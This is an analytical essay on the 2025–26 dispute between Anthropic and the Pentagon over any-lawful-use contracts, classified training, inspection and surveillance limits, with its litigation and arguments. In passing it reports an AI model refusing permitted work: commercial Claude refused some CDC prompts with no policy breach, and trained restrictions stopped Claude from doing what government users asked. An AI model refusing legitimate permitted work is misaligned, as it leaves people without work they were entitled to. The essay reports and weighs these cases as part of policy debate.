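# Whether government demands for access to AI training data and classified systems conflict with developers' safety commitments

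## What governments ask for and what AI developers have promised

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks with little supervision. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, build the most capable ones. Governments buy these models, regulate their developers and sometimes investigate their users, and in each role they ask for some form of access. The companies have published limits on how customers may use their models and promises about how they will test and guard them.

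In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) and Anthropic publicly disagreed over how the government could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a risk to national security. In disputes like this one, "access" and "safety commitments" can each refer to several arrangements that work quite differently.

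### Four kinds of access

| Request | Who gains access | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Use on classified networks without the developer's limits | Military and intelligence users | The finished model, for any lawful task |
| Training on classified data | The developer's cleared staff, and the model itself | Government secrets |
| Inspection | A regulator, a testing body or a defence agency | The developer's model, its weights or its training corpus |
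| Users' conversations | Police, intelligence agencies or courts | What people and firms have typed into a model, and its answers |

A classified network is a government computer system cleared for secret information. Outsiders, including the company that supplied the software, normally cannot see into it. According to a February 2026 Reuters report relayed in Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, the US military uses such networks to plan missions and select targets, but at the time most AI tools built for the military ran only on unclassified systems and did administrative work. Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems, as Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported, and it was available there through Anthropic's partnership with the software contractor Palantir. OpenAI's ChatGPT,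 Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified systems, where the companies had agreed to lift the models' ordinary safeguards.

The Pentagon wants all such models at every level of classification, under contracts that let the government use them for any lawful purpose, whatever the developer's own policy says. The contract term that allows this can be called an any-lawful-use clause. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out this official policy in the Department of War's (2026) strategy memorandum of 9 January, where he wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

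This gives the government use of the model and little more. Anthropic gives a copy of Claude to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and its part in the deployment ends there. The company cannot read the prompts that military users type. It also cannot alter the model or shut it down, and its evidence on this point was unrebutted, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon does not learn from such a contract how Anthropic trained Claude or what data it used.

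A contract term does not change how a model behaves, however. A model trained to refuse certain requests may also refuse them on a classified network, so officials who want unrestricted use have a reason to ask for different training as well. There is some evidence that they have. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) describes a Pentagon contract document, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, that refers to "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. The Pentagon said that no active contract with the company contains the phrase, although a government lawyer had at first confirmed the document as the signed version. Even if the signed contract omitted the phrase, OpenAI itself says that the Pentagon proposed it.

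When a developer trains a model on classified data, the government gives access rather than requesting it. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the Pentagon has been planning secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on secret material. Previously, the companies' models could read classified data but could not be trained on it. When a model reads a secret report to answer a question, the report is only input for that task, and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, changes the weights. Surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could then become embedded in the model, a risk MIT Technology Review raised in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

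Under the plan, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, only company staff with a security clearance could access it, and trials on unclassified data would come first. The resulting models would be separate versions for military use, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The unclassified text of the January memorandum does not order training on classified data, but it removes some of the obstacles. Hegseth authorised the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to release any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and gave officials who deny that office's own data requests seven days to justify the denial.

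Government inspection of an AI model can take several forms. Officials can test the model from outside by giving it prompts and studying the answers, which is called pre-release testing when a government body does it before the public can use the model. They can also ask for the weights, which allow whoever holds them to run and alter the model. Or they can ask about the training corpus, the data on which the developer trained the model, which may include copyrighted works and personal information. These requests are so different that a developer could reasonably agree to outside testing and refuse to hand over its weights.

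The Pentagon already does the mildest of these. Before each new Claude model enters operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test its security and its behaviour on prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluation. In the spring of 2026, the company also briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos, a new model meant for defensive cybersecurity work, before it let anyone outside use it. The unclassified text of the January memorandum does not demand weights or a training corpus, but it does require benchmarks of what Hegseth calls "model objectivity" and enough documentation for other firms to connect their own software.

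Demands about training data come mostly from regulators elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them, and it allows the European Commission to evaluate those models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to explain the source, scale and type of their training data to supervising authorities on request.

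Requests for users' conversations affect people who have no contract with the government. For example, an investigator might serve a warrant on a developer for everything a suspect has typed into a chatbot. These requests have little to do with the military's own use of AI. When a soldier uses Claude on a classified network, the prompts and responses are government data, and Anthropic cannot see them.

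It also differs from the surveillance that Anthropic objected to. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives the example that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. The records in that example come from outside Anthropic, and the model analyses them. The objection is therefore to how the model is used, and a developer could in principle resist that use while still answering every lawful warrant for its customers' chats.

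### The promises these requests may touch

Most of the American argument has been about usage policies, the contractual lists of what customers may not do with a developer's model. The software does not have to enforce these restrictions. Anthropic has applied one version of its policy to commercial customers and a looser one to the Pentagon's work. As of January 2026, the looser version permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this policy as "a purely contractual limit".

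Safeguards are technical measures that make a model refuse requests, or that detect or block certain uses. On commercial Claude, Anthropic runs real-time systems that can spot activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the family of models it built for national security customers, has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene or change what the model does. Amodei's public statement calls the two exceptions "safeguards", but on the Pentagon's systems they were contract terms that Anthropic did not enforce technically.

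Developers also restrict their models through training, separately from their usage policies. The judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) described how Anthropic has disabled Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. They also described how it trains the model to conform to a "constitution", a document of principles such as balancing helpfulness against the avoidance of harm and respecting individual privacy. Trained behaviour is part of the model's weights, so it remains wherever the model is deployed, and a developer cannot switch it off by signing a new contract. It can also hinder customers the developer wants to serve. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, although no one had broken a usage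 policy. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to enable the agency's work.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published promise to test its most capable models for severe risks, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, and to apply specified safeguards before release. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. The developer has these duties whoever the customer is. The two exceptions that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon come from its usage policy, not from its framework. People who say that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to abandon its "safety commitments" are right about the usage policy, but they have yet to show that the Pentagon asked it to abandon commitments in the framework.

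The Pentagon's wish for speed affects testing. In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment being the effort to make a model follow human intentions), and he told his staff to arrange for the newest models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release. A developer should have finished the tests its own framework requires before that release, so the deadline mainly limits the time for the Pentagon's evaluation. A version built only for the military might have no public release, in which case the 30-day rule gives no assurance that the developer has finished its tests.

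Developers' promises about data cover how long they keep what customers type, whether they train on it, and to whom they disclose it. Developers commonly promise business customers not to train on their data by default. Their privacy policies also commonly allow disclosure where the law requires it, so a company that obeys a valid warrant for a user's chats will usually have kept its promise. Complying with a demand for conversations in bulk, or without legal process, would be harder to reconcile with such a promise.

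### Three senses of "conflict"

People who say that a government's demand conflicts with a developer's promise may mean any of three things, and an argument that establishes one often has no bearing on the others.

The plainest kind is *direct conflict*, where no one can both meet the demand and keep the promise. A contract cannot permit the Pentagon every lawful use of Claude and also forbid it to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, if some such surveillance is lawful. If all such surveillance were already illegal, the any-lawful-use clause and Anthropic's limit would exclude the same conduct, and choosing between them would make no practical difference. Amodei says some of it is legal today because the law has not caught up with the technology.

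*Loss of assurance* occurs when a developer can agree to a demand without withdrawing its promise, but can no longer keep the promise or check that others are keeping it. This was true of Anthropic's two limits before anyone asked the company to drop them. The limits were in the usage policy for the Pentagon's work, but Anthropic could not directly see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them. In February 2026, one source told Axios that Anthropic did have visibility and was confident that its policies were being followed, while another doubted that it could see enough. The later court record supports the second source's account.

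*Conflict through pressure* occurs when a developer could keep its promise and is free to refuse the government's demand, but gives the promise up because refusing would be too damaging. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that if they did not accept "all lawful uses" he would cut the company off from the Pentagon, from everyone affiliated with it and from every other agency. Anthropic refused. It has since estimated that the government's measures, if fully enforced, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The pressure did not make Anthropic give up its promise, but it could still lead other companies to give up theirs. A person close to the talks acknowledged to Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for negotiations with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

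A single demand can raise all of these problems at once, and solving one may not solve another. For example, if both sides agreed on wording they could sign, the direct conflict would end, but the developer still could not see what happened on the network.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon to March 2026

In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California assembled the most complete public chronology from both sides' emails and declarations and the government's file. Most of the chronology is undisputed.

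American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude received the government's highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. In July the Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the department. OpenAI, Google and xAI also agreed that year to develop military prototypes. In August Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced that Claude Gov would be available to all three branches of government. Throughout this period,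 the Pentagon's usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The disagreement began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform meant to bring commercial AI models to some three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions.

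From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued the point by email and exchanged draft contract language. Michael later said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy.

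Hegseth's memorandum, signed on 9 January 2026, gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Six days later Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the limits Anthropic proposed. He wrote that they were based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not a judgement of the military's expertise in its own operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. That month he also published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and AI weapons in democracies. The press began to report on the talks the same month.

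A military operation added to the strain. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in it when talking to a software vendor. Axios linked the complaint to the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and reported that Anthropic denied raising concerns. Amodei told the Pentagon before the end of February that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

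Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He did not describe Anthropic's models as unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, which bars the supplier from certain contracts. He said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

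Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. In his statement, Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government and said the company had never objected to particular operations. He supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence and did not rule out fully autonomous weapons in the future, but said today's models are not reliable enough to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, and promised a smooth handover if the Pentagon chose another supplier.

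President Trump posted his response at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company, but that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Several civilian agencies cut off access to Claude the same day or early the following week. Also on 27 February, OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks.

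Michael wrote a four-page memorandum justifying the designation afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter, dated the day before, informing it that it was a supply-chain risk under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers purchases for national security systems. Hegseth made a separate determination under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also on 3 March according to the appeals judges' timeline in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Negotiations had not quite stopped, and on the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei what appears to have been new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

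On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer instructed the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defence companies. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws must be filed in different courts. The California court set aside the section 3252 designation in August 2026, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September, and Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the removal went ahead. Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports Michael's estimate that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved from Claude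 to other companies' models by 10 September.

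## The case that the law is the only limit a government should accept

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov under a usage policy that contained both of Anthropic's limits. A year later, government lawyers told a court that the company's terms of service had "become unacceptable to the Executive Branch", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026). The reasons are spread over statements by Hegseth and Michael, the government's court filings, and the publications of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that filed a brief on the government's side. No official has set them out as a single argument, but they fit together as one:

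1. Decisions about the use of force belong to officials who answer to voters.
2. Once the military depends on a product in its operations, a supplier's limit on that product works as a veto over the operations.
3. A commander cannot stop in the middle of an operation to ask a company's permission.
4. The law already forbids what the military ought not to do.
5. A developer that accepts an any-lawful-use clause therefore gives up nothing it was entitled to keep.

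### Who should decide about force

Hegseth posted on 27 February that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". After a judge temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, Michael wrote on X that her ruling "seeks to upend" the president's role as commander in chief, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. O’Neill (2026), the America First Policy Institute's chief legal affairs officer, objected to leaving operational control to "a private permission structure" in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*.

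This is the usual argument for civilian control of the military. If an operation goes badly, Congress can impeach the defence secretary and voters can replace the president, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are good and most people like them, because the company could change them or come under new owners without voters having a say.

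Amodei agrees that the government should make military decisions, but he and the Pentagon disagree about which decisions are military. Judge Rita Lin described the two positions in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Anthropic says Claude is not ready for two particular uses, and the Pentagon says it must be the one to decide what its AI tools can safely do. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, while the Pentagon knows more about the conditions Claude would work in and has to answer for the results.

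Accountability to voters also depends on someone finding out what happened, which is difficult when the government's use of a system is secret. That is a good reason for Congress to watch more closely, but a weaker one for letting a company decide.

### How a contract term could become a veto

A buyer who accepts a seller's condition does not normally give the seller a veto, because the buyer can go elsewhere. The argument that a supplier's conditions amount to a veto therefore holds only if the military depends on that supplier. In early 2026 it did, since Claude was the only model on its classified systems. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports Michael's description of a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues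 that a company cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He adds that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

At first the government described this veto as much like an off switch. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Government lawyers made a similar claim in the 40-page brief they filed on 17 March, according to Frenkel (2026). The claim proved wrong, because Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model. The company told the appeals court that no "kill switch" exists, according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026). It also cannot patch Claude like ordinary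 software and has to train a new model to replace the old one.

By July, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, was talking about future models. Parloff (2026), paraphrasing the hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reported Harlow's argument that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification but cannot do this with a large AI model. Harlow said the Pentagon needs the latest models, and the developer could add an undisclosed restriction to each new one. He feared that a future version could contain a "corporate moral judgment."

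This version is more plausible, and two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel accepted it. They noted that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

But the same worry applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and a company that has signed an any-lawful-use clause can still train its model to refuse things. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, pointed out that a real saboteur would promise whatever the Pentagon wanted rather than take a public stand on two contract terms. Harlow answered that the Pentagon has to trust its AI suppliers to disclose their restrictions, and that Anthropic had lost that trust. A company that openly objects to some lawful uses may be more likely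 to train its objections into the model. But if that is the danger, the Pentagon should ask for disclosure and testing of what the model refuses, because deleting two terms from a contract doesn't change the model's training.

Even if these objections are right, companies could still exercise a slower kind of veto. Anthropic could decline to supply its next model, or a contractor that had agreed to the usage policy could turn down a task for fear of breaching it. These refusals would not stop a mission already under way, but they could leave the military looking for a substitute at a bad time.

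### The December meeting

The Pentagon's main evidence that Anthropic wanted a say during operations is a meeting on 4 December 2025. In his account of the negotiations to the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026), Michael said that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of terms listing things he could not do with Anthropic's models, including planning missile or bomb strikes. He thought such a contract would suit an insurance company better.

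In the talks that followed, Michael tested the limits with scenarios. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep, and only an AI-directed laser can respond in time. Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles are approaching, the military has 90 seconds to act, and no human can shoot them down. Michael says Anthropic's representatives replied that this might be an exception too, "but just call me every time something happens". In his memorandum of 2 March, he recast this reply as Anthropic asserting "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

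Anthropic denies the accusation. In *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) quoted a company spokesman who called it "patently false" and said that every version of the contract language Anthropic had proposed would have allowed missile defence. People familiar with Anthropic's view told him that the company had offered a specific exception for missile defence. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his version. However, the accounts from the Pentagon's side do not fully match. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the exchange took place in January and concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile.

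Both sides could be partly right. Someone from Anthropic may have suggested a phone call in conversation, and the company may then have allowed missile defence in its drafts. If it did, nobody would have needed to call, and the most dramatic example would no longer support the Pentagon's case.

Michael's better point is that a list of exceptions can't cover cases nobody has thought of. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he recalled telling Anthropic, "nor can I predict the future." A senior Pentagon official made the same point to Albergotti, saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

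Armed forces already fight under rules written in advance, and officers who meet an unforeseen case ask a superior or a military lawyer. But those people, unlike a company, are inside the chain of command. Timing also matters, because whether a weapon may choose and attack targets without a human is mostly settled during design and testing. The Pentagon could therefore normally raise the question with a supplier months before anyone fires. This is less reassuring for a general-purpose model than for a missile, because users can find new tasks for the model in the field.

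### The question about a raid

Michael called the other episode the real "trigger point". He told Pirate Wires that Palantir had used Claude while taking part in the January raid that captured Maduro, and that a senior Anthropic executive later asked someone at Palantir how the model had been used. Michael took this as an attempt to obtain classified information. He also said Anthropic had implied that it might withdraw the software or add a restriction if it disliked the answer. A senior Palantir executive was alarmed and told the Pentagon.

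Anthropic says this account is false and that it has raised no concerns with any industry partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Amodei also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

The official accounts differ on important points. Michael told the magazine that the question came after the raid, but he wrote in his memorandum that it came "during a time of active military operations", and the appeals judges referred to an "ongoing" operation. He also wrote in the memorandum that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use, but the judges described a dispute over whether the contract prohibited it.

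At the July hearing, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California asked what the executive had said. Harlow replied that the details were unsuitable for the public record, but that the executive had asked whether it was right to use Claude in the operation. Lin was not persuaded, and found in her August order that the government's file does not show whether the concern was about Claude's abilities, about morality or law, or about something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use.

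A contractor doing military work began to worry about the next operation after its supplier asked a question. On the public evidence, this is a weak reason to think that Anthropic would interfere with a mission, but it does show how a usage policy can unsettle a customer without anyone enforcing it.

### What the law already forbids

A senior Pentagon official said in February that the department had only issued lawful orders and that the military would be responsible for using Anthropic's tools legally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech*. Michael adds that the department already follows its own policies and safety tests and the rules of bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. He also says mass surveillance is "not our business".

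Amodei disputes that existing law is adequate. Some gaps in the law would not defeat the government's argument, because its supporters can say that Congress should fill them and that a company has no authority to do so. But the government cannot treat Anthropic's limits as redundant. Michael complained in his memorandum that the terms would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law", and he openly wants some of what they restrict. His example is Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield partly based in space, where he says a human would have no time to identify and shoot a target.

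### Whether a supplier may sell with conditions

Michael told reporters that a company cannot sell AI to the Department of War and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026). Critics could object that weapons makers and software firms have long attached conditions to their military sales.

It is hard to find a clear case of an arms manufacturer that sold a weapon and kept a say over how the military used it. Software is a better example of suppliers keeping some control after a sale, because they routinely restrict how a customer may copy, modify or share it. But those restrictions have little to do with which missions the military may use the software for. The Pentagon also bargains over rights to copy, modify and share software, and in August 2025 it published a guide to help its contracting officers acquire intellectual property rights in military AI systems. Business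 Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the guide as a response to problems with earlier purchases.

The closest precedent is Claude, which the Pentagon accepted for secret work with the two limits in place. Michael blames Biden administration officials, who he says were "asleep at the wheel" when they signed the first deals. That may explain the 2024 contracts, but not the Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, which came six months into President Trump's term.

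The argument is weakest at its last step. The other premises, if right, give the Pentagon good reason not to buy a model on Anthropic's terms, but they don't show that Anthropic has to sell one on the Pentagon's. A group of former national security officials made this objection in a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, arguing that a private company may configure its products as it likes for lawful uses and that the Pentagon may refuse to buy them. Lin wrote in March that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

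O'Neill answers that a company which sells into the defence system and markets itself as indispensable has lost the right to decide when the country may use its technology. This argument is more convincing the harder the company is to replace. It had some force in February, but much less by September, when most of the classified work had moved to other models. It would be strongest if every capable developer insisted on the same limits, because the Pentagon could not then avoid them by switching suppliers, and a few companies would in effect be setting military policy.

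Few independent commentators outside the government have defended its position. Eastman (2026) does so in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, on the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection. She welcomed the September ruling as support for a modest version of Hegseth's central point, that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The ruling may not last, since Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. The America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in that court, against 15 briefs for Anthropic. Those numbers mostly reflect opposition to the designation, whose legality is a separate matter. Hardly anyone disputes Eastman's version of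 the point, since Anthropic, Lin and the former officials all accept that the Pentagon may use other suppliers.

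## The case that developers should keep limits of their own

Anthropic's supporters mostly accept that the Pentagon may buy AI from someone else, and they give three reasons why a developer can be right to refuse some uses of its model. The reliability argument is that the company that built a model knows where it fails, and that today's models fail too often for lethal autonomous warfare. The values argument is that some lawful uses would damage democracy however well the model worked. The freedom argument is that a seller may decline a buyer's terms for any reason, and the buyer may go elsewhere.

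In his February statement, Amodei defended the weapons limit mainly on grounds of reliability and the surveillance limit on grounds of values. The freedom argument supports both limits, and would equally support a limit that most people found silly.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, blurs the difference between two problems by calling the use of Claude in both weapons and surveillance unsafe. The problem with weapons is a defect in Claude, which could make an error that contributes to the death of American troops or civilians. With surveillance, the problem lies in the law, which does not account for what AI can do with enormous quantities of information about Americans.

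### Reliability and autonomous weapons

Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets with no human involved. He supports partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine. He argues that today's models are unreliable and that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to show the judgement of trained soldiers. He says the guardrails these weapons would need do not exist today.

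Some people who build competing models agree with him. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity within hours of its lawsuits, according to *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026). In *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*, Protect Democracy, which filed the brief for them, describes the weapons limit as applying to "currently available AI systems". Employees of both companies warned the California court about autonomous weapons again in June, according to *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026).

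The signers work for Anthropic's competitors, so their support is better evidence than Anthropic's own word. But Amodei's statement gives no failure rates or test results, so outsiders have to take much of the claim on trust.

In defending itself against the charge of sabotage, Anthropic told the appeals court that the government can directly test any aspect of a model's behaviour before deploying it. That also weakened the company's claim to special knowledge, because if the government can do this, the Pentagon could find out for itself whether Claude is fit for use in a weapon. Anthropic could answer that testers find only the failures they think to look for, and that it has watched the model throughout its training.

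Even then, knowing about a defect is normally a reason to warn the buyer. A company that refuses the sale must also believe it shares responsibility for the people its product might harm. Amodei believes this, and says Anthropic will not "knowingly provide a product" that puts American troops and civilians at risk. The Pentagon can dispute his evidence about the model, but it can't settle what Anthropic should feel responsible for by testing the model.

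Some critics think the reliability argument should have led Anthropic to a wider limit. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) describes a brief in which four organisations, supporting neither side, object that Anthropic's limit overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI. If Claude picks the wrong building, the mistake can still endanger civilians even when an officer must approve the strike. Anthropic's limit makes sense if the officer is likely to catch the mistake, which depends on how much time and independent information the officer has. A tired officer approving targets every few minutes may catch very few mistakes.

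Realistic trials could refute the reliability argument. They would have to include an enemy trying to deceive the system, and show that a weapon using the model made no more fatal errors than the people or equipment it would replace. The comparison matters because sometimes the only alternative to an imperfect weapon is no defense at all. In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) considers AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but makes an exception for stopping a missile already in the air that nobody could otherwise stop in time. Michael made much the same argument to Anthropic in their talks.

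If next year's model passed every such test, the reliability objection would be gone by Amodei's own account. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". But the limit would not lapse automatically, because his other condition concerns oversight and guardrails, which the Pentagon or Congress would have to create.

Amodei does not say which tests would be enough, what the guardrails would be or who would decide whether they were in place. If Anthropic alone decides, the Pentagon has reason to worry that a limit presented as temporary will never be lifted. The company's position would be much easier to defend if it named the tests in advance.

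Some opponents of autonomous weapons would keep the limit whatever the tests showed. Irpan does not want fully autonomous weapons to exist. A joint statement published by Amnesty International USA quotes Amodei on reliability, then raises concerns beyond malfunction about how AI transforms military operations. Its signatories deny that a human in the loop or guardrails in the model can now prevent the deadly consequences of finding and striking targets faster. These arguments about weapons rest on values, and Anthropic has not adopted them.

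### Values and surveillance

A better model would make the surveillance problem worse, because it could combine scattered records more reliably and give the government a more complete picture of each person's life.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), two groups that campaign on privacy, explained how this could work in a brief supporting Anthropic, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They give the example of a dataset that the government has bought, containing the movements of thousands of phones but no names or numbers. AI can match the phones to their owners, then add the owners' web browsing and social media posts. Work that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months could take moments. The government would know where people worship, whom they meet and where their children go to school.

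Irpan argues that the government already holds or can buy a great deal of information about each citizen, and that the practical limit on surveillance is the labour of putting it together. If AI removes that labour, people lose a protection that was never written into law.

The ACLU and CDT list the likely harms, including watchlists of people with unpopular views, investigations that single out disfavoured groups, and people saying less because they think someone is watching. These harms could all occur even if the model made no mistakes. The two groups take no position on the weapons limit, which they set aside as outside the scope of their brief.

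The same friction also slows investigations that most people would want to succeed. Irpan accepts this delay and says he is content with a less efficient government when that preserves civil liberties. Anthropic's limit causes somewhat less delay because it does not cover foreign intelligence work.

The Pentagon could refute the values argument by showing that it can analyse such data in bulk without these harms, perhaps because an independent body approves each search and can punish abuse. Congress could also weaken the argument. Amodei's claim that the law has not caught up with AI implies that legislators would forbid mass surveillance if they considered it. If Congress openly debated AI surveillance and authorised it, he would be wrong about that, and Anthropic would be disagreeing with an elected legislature about democratic values. Anthropic could still refuse to take part, but its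 case would rest mostly on its freedom to refuse.

### Freedom to refuse

Anthropic told the appeals court that if the two sides cannot agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together". The company is not asking a judge in either of its lawsuits to make the Pentagon buy Claude. Former judges appointed by presidents of both parties wrote in a brief, quoted by the television station KVIA, that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic."

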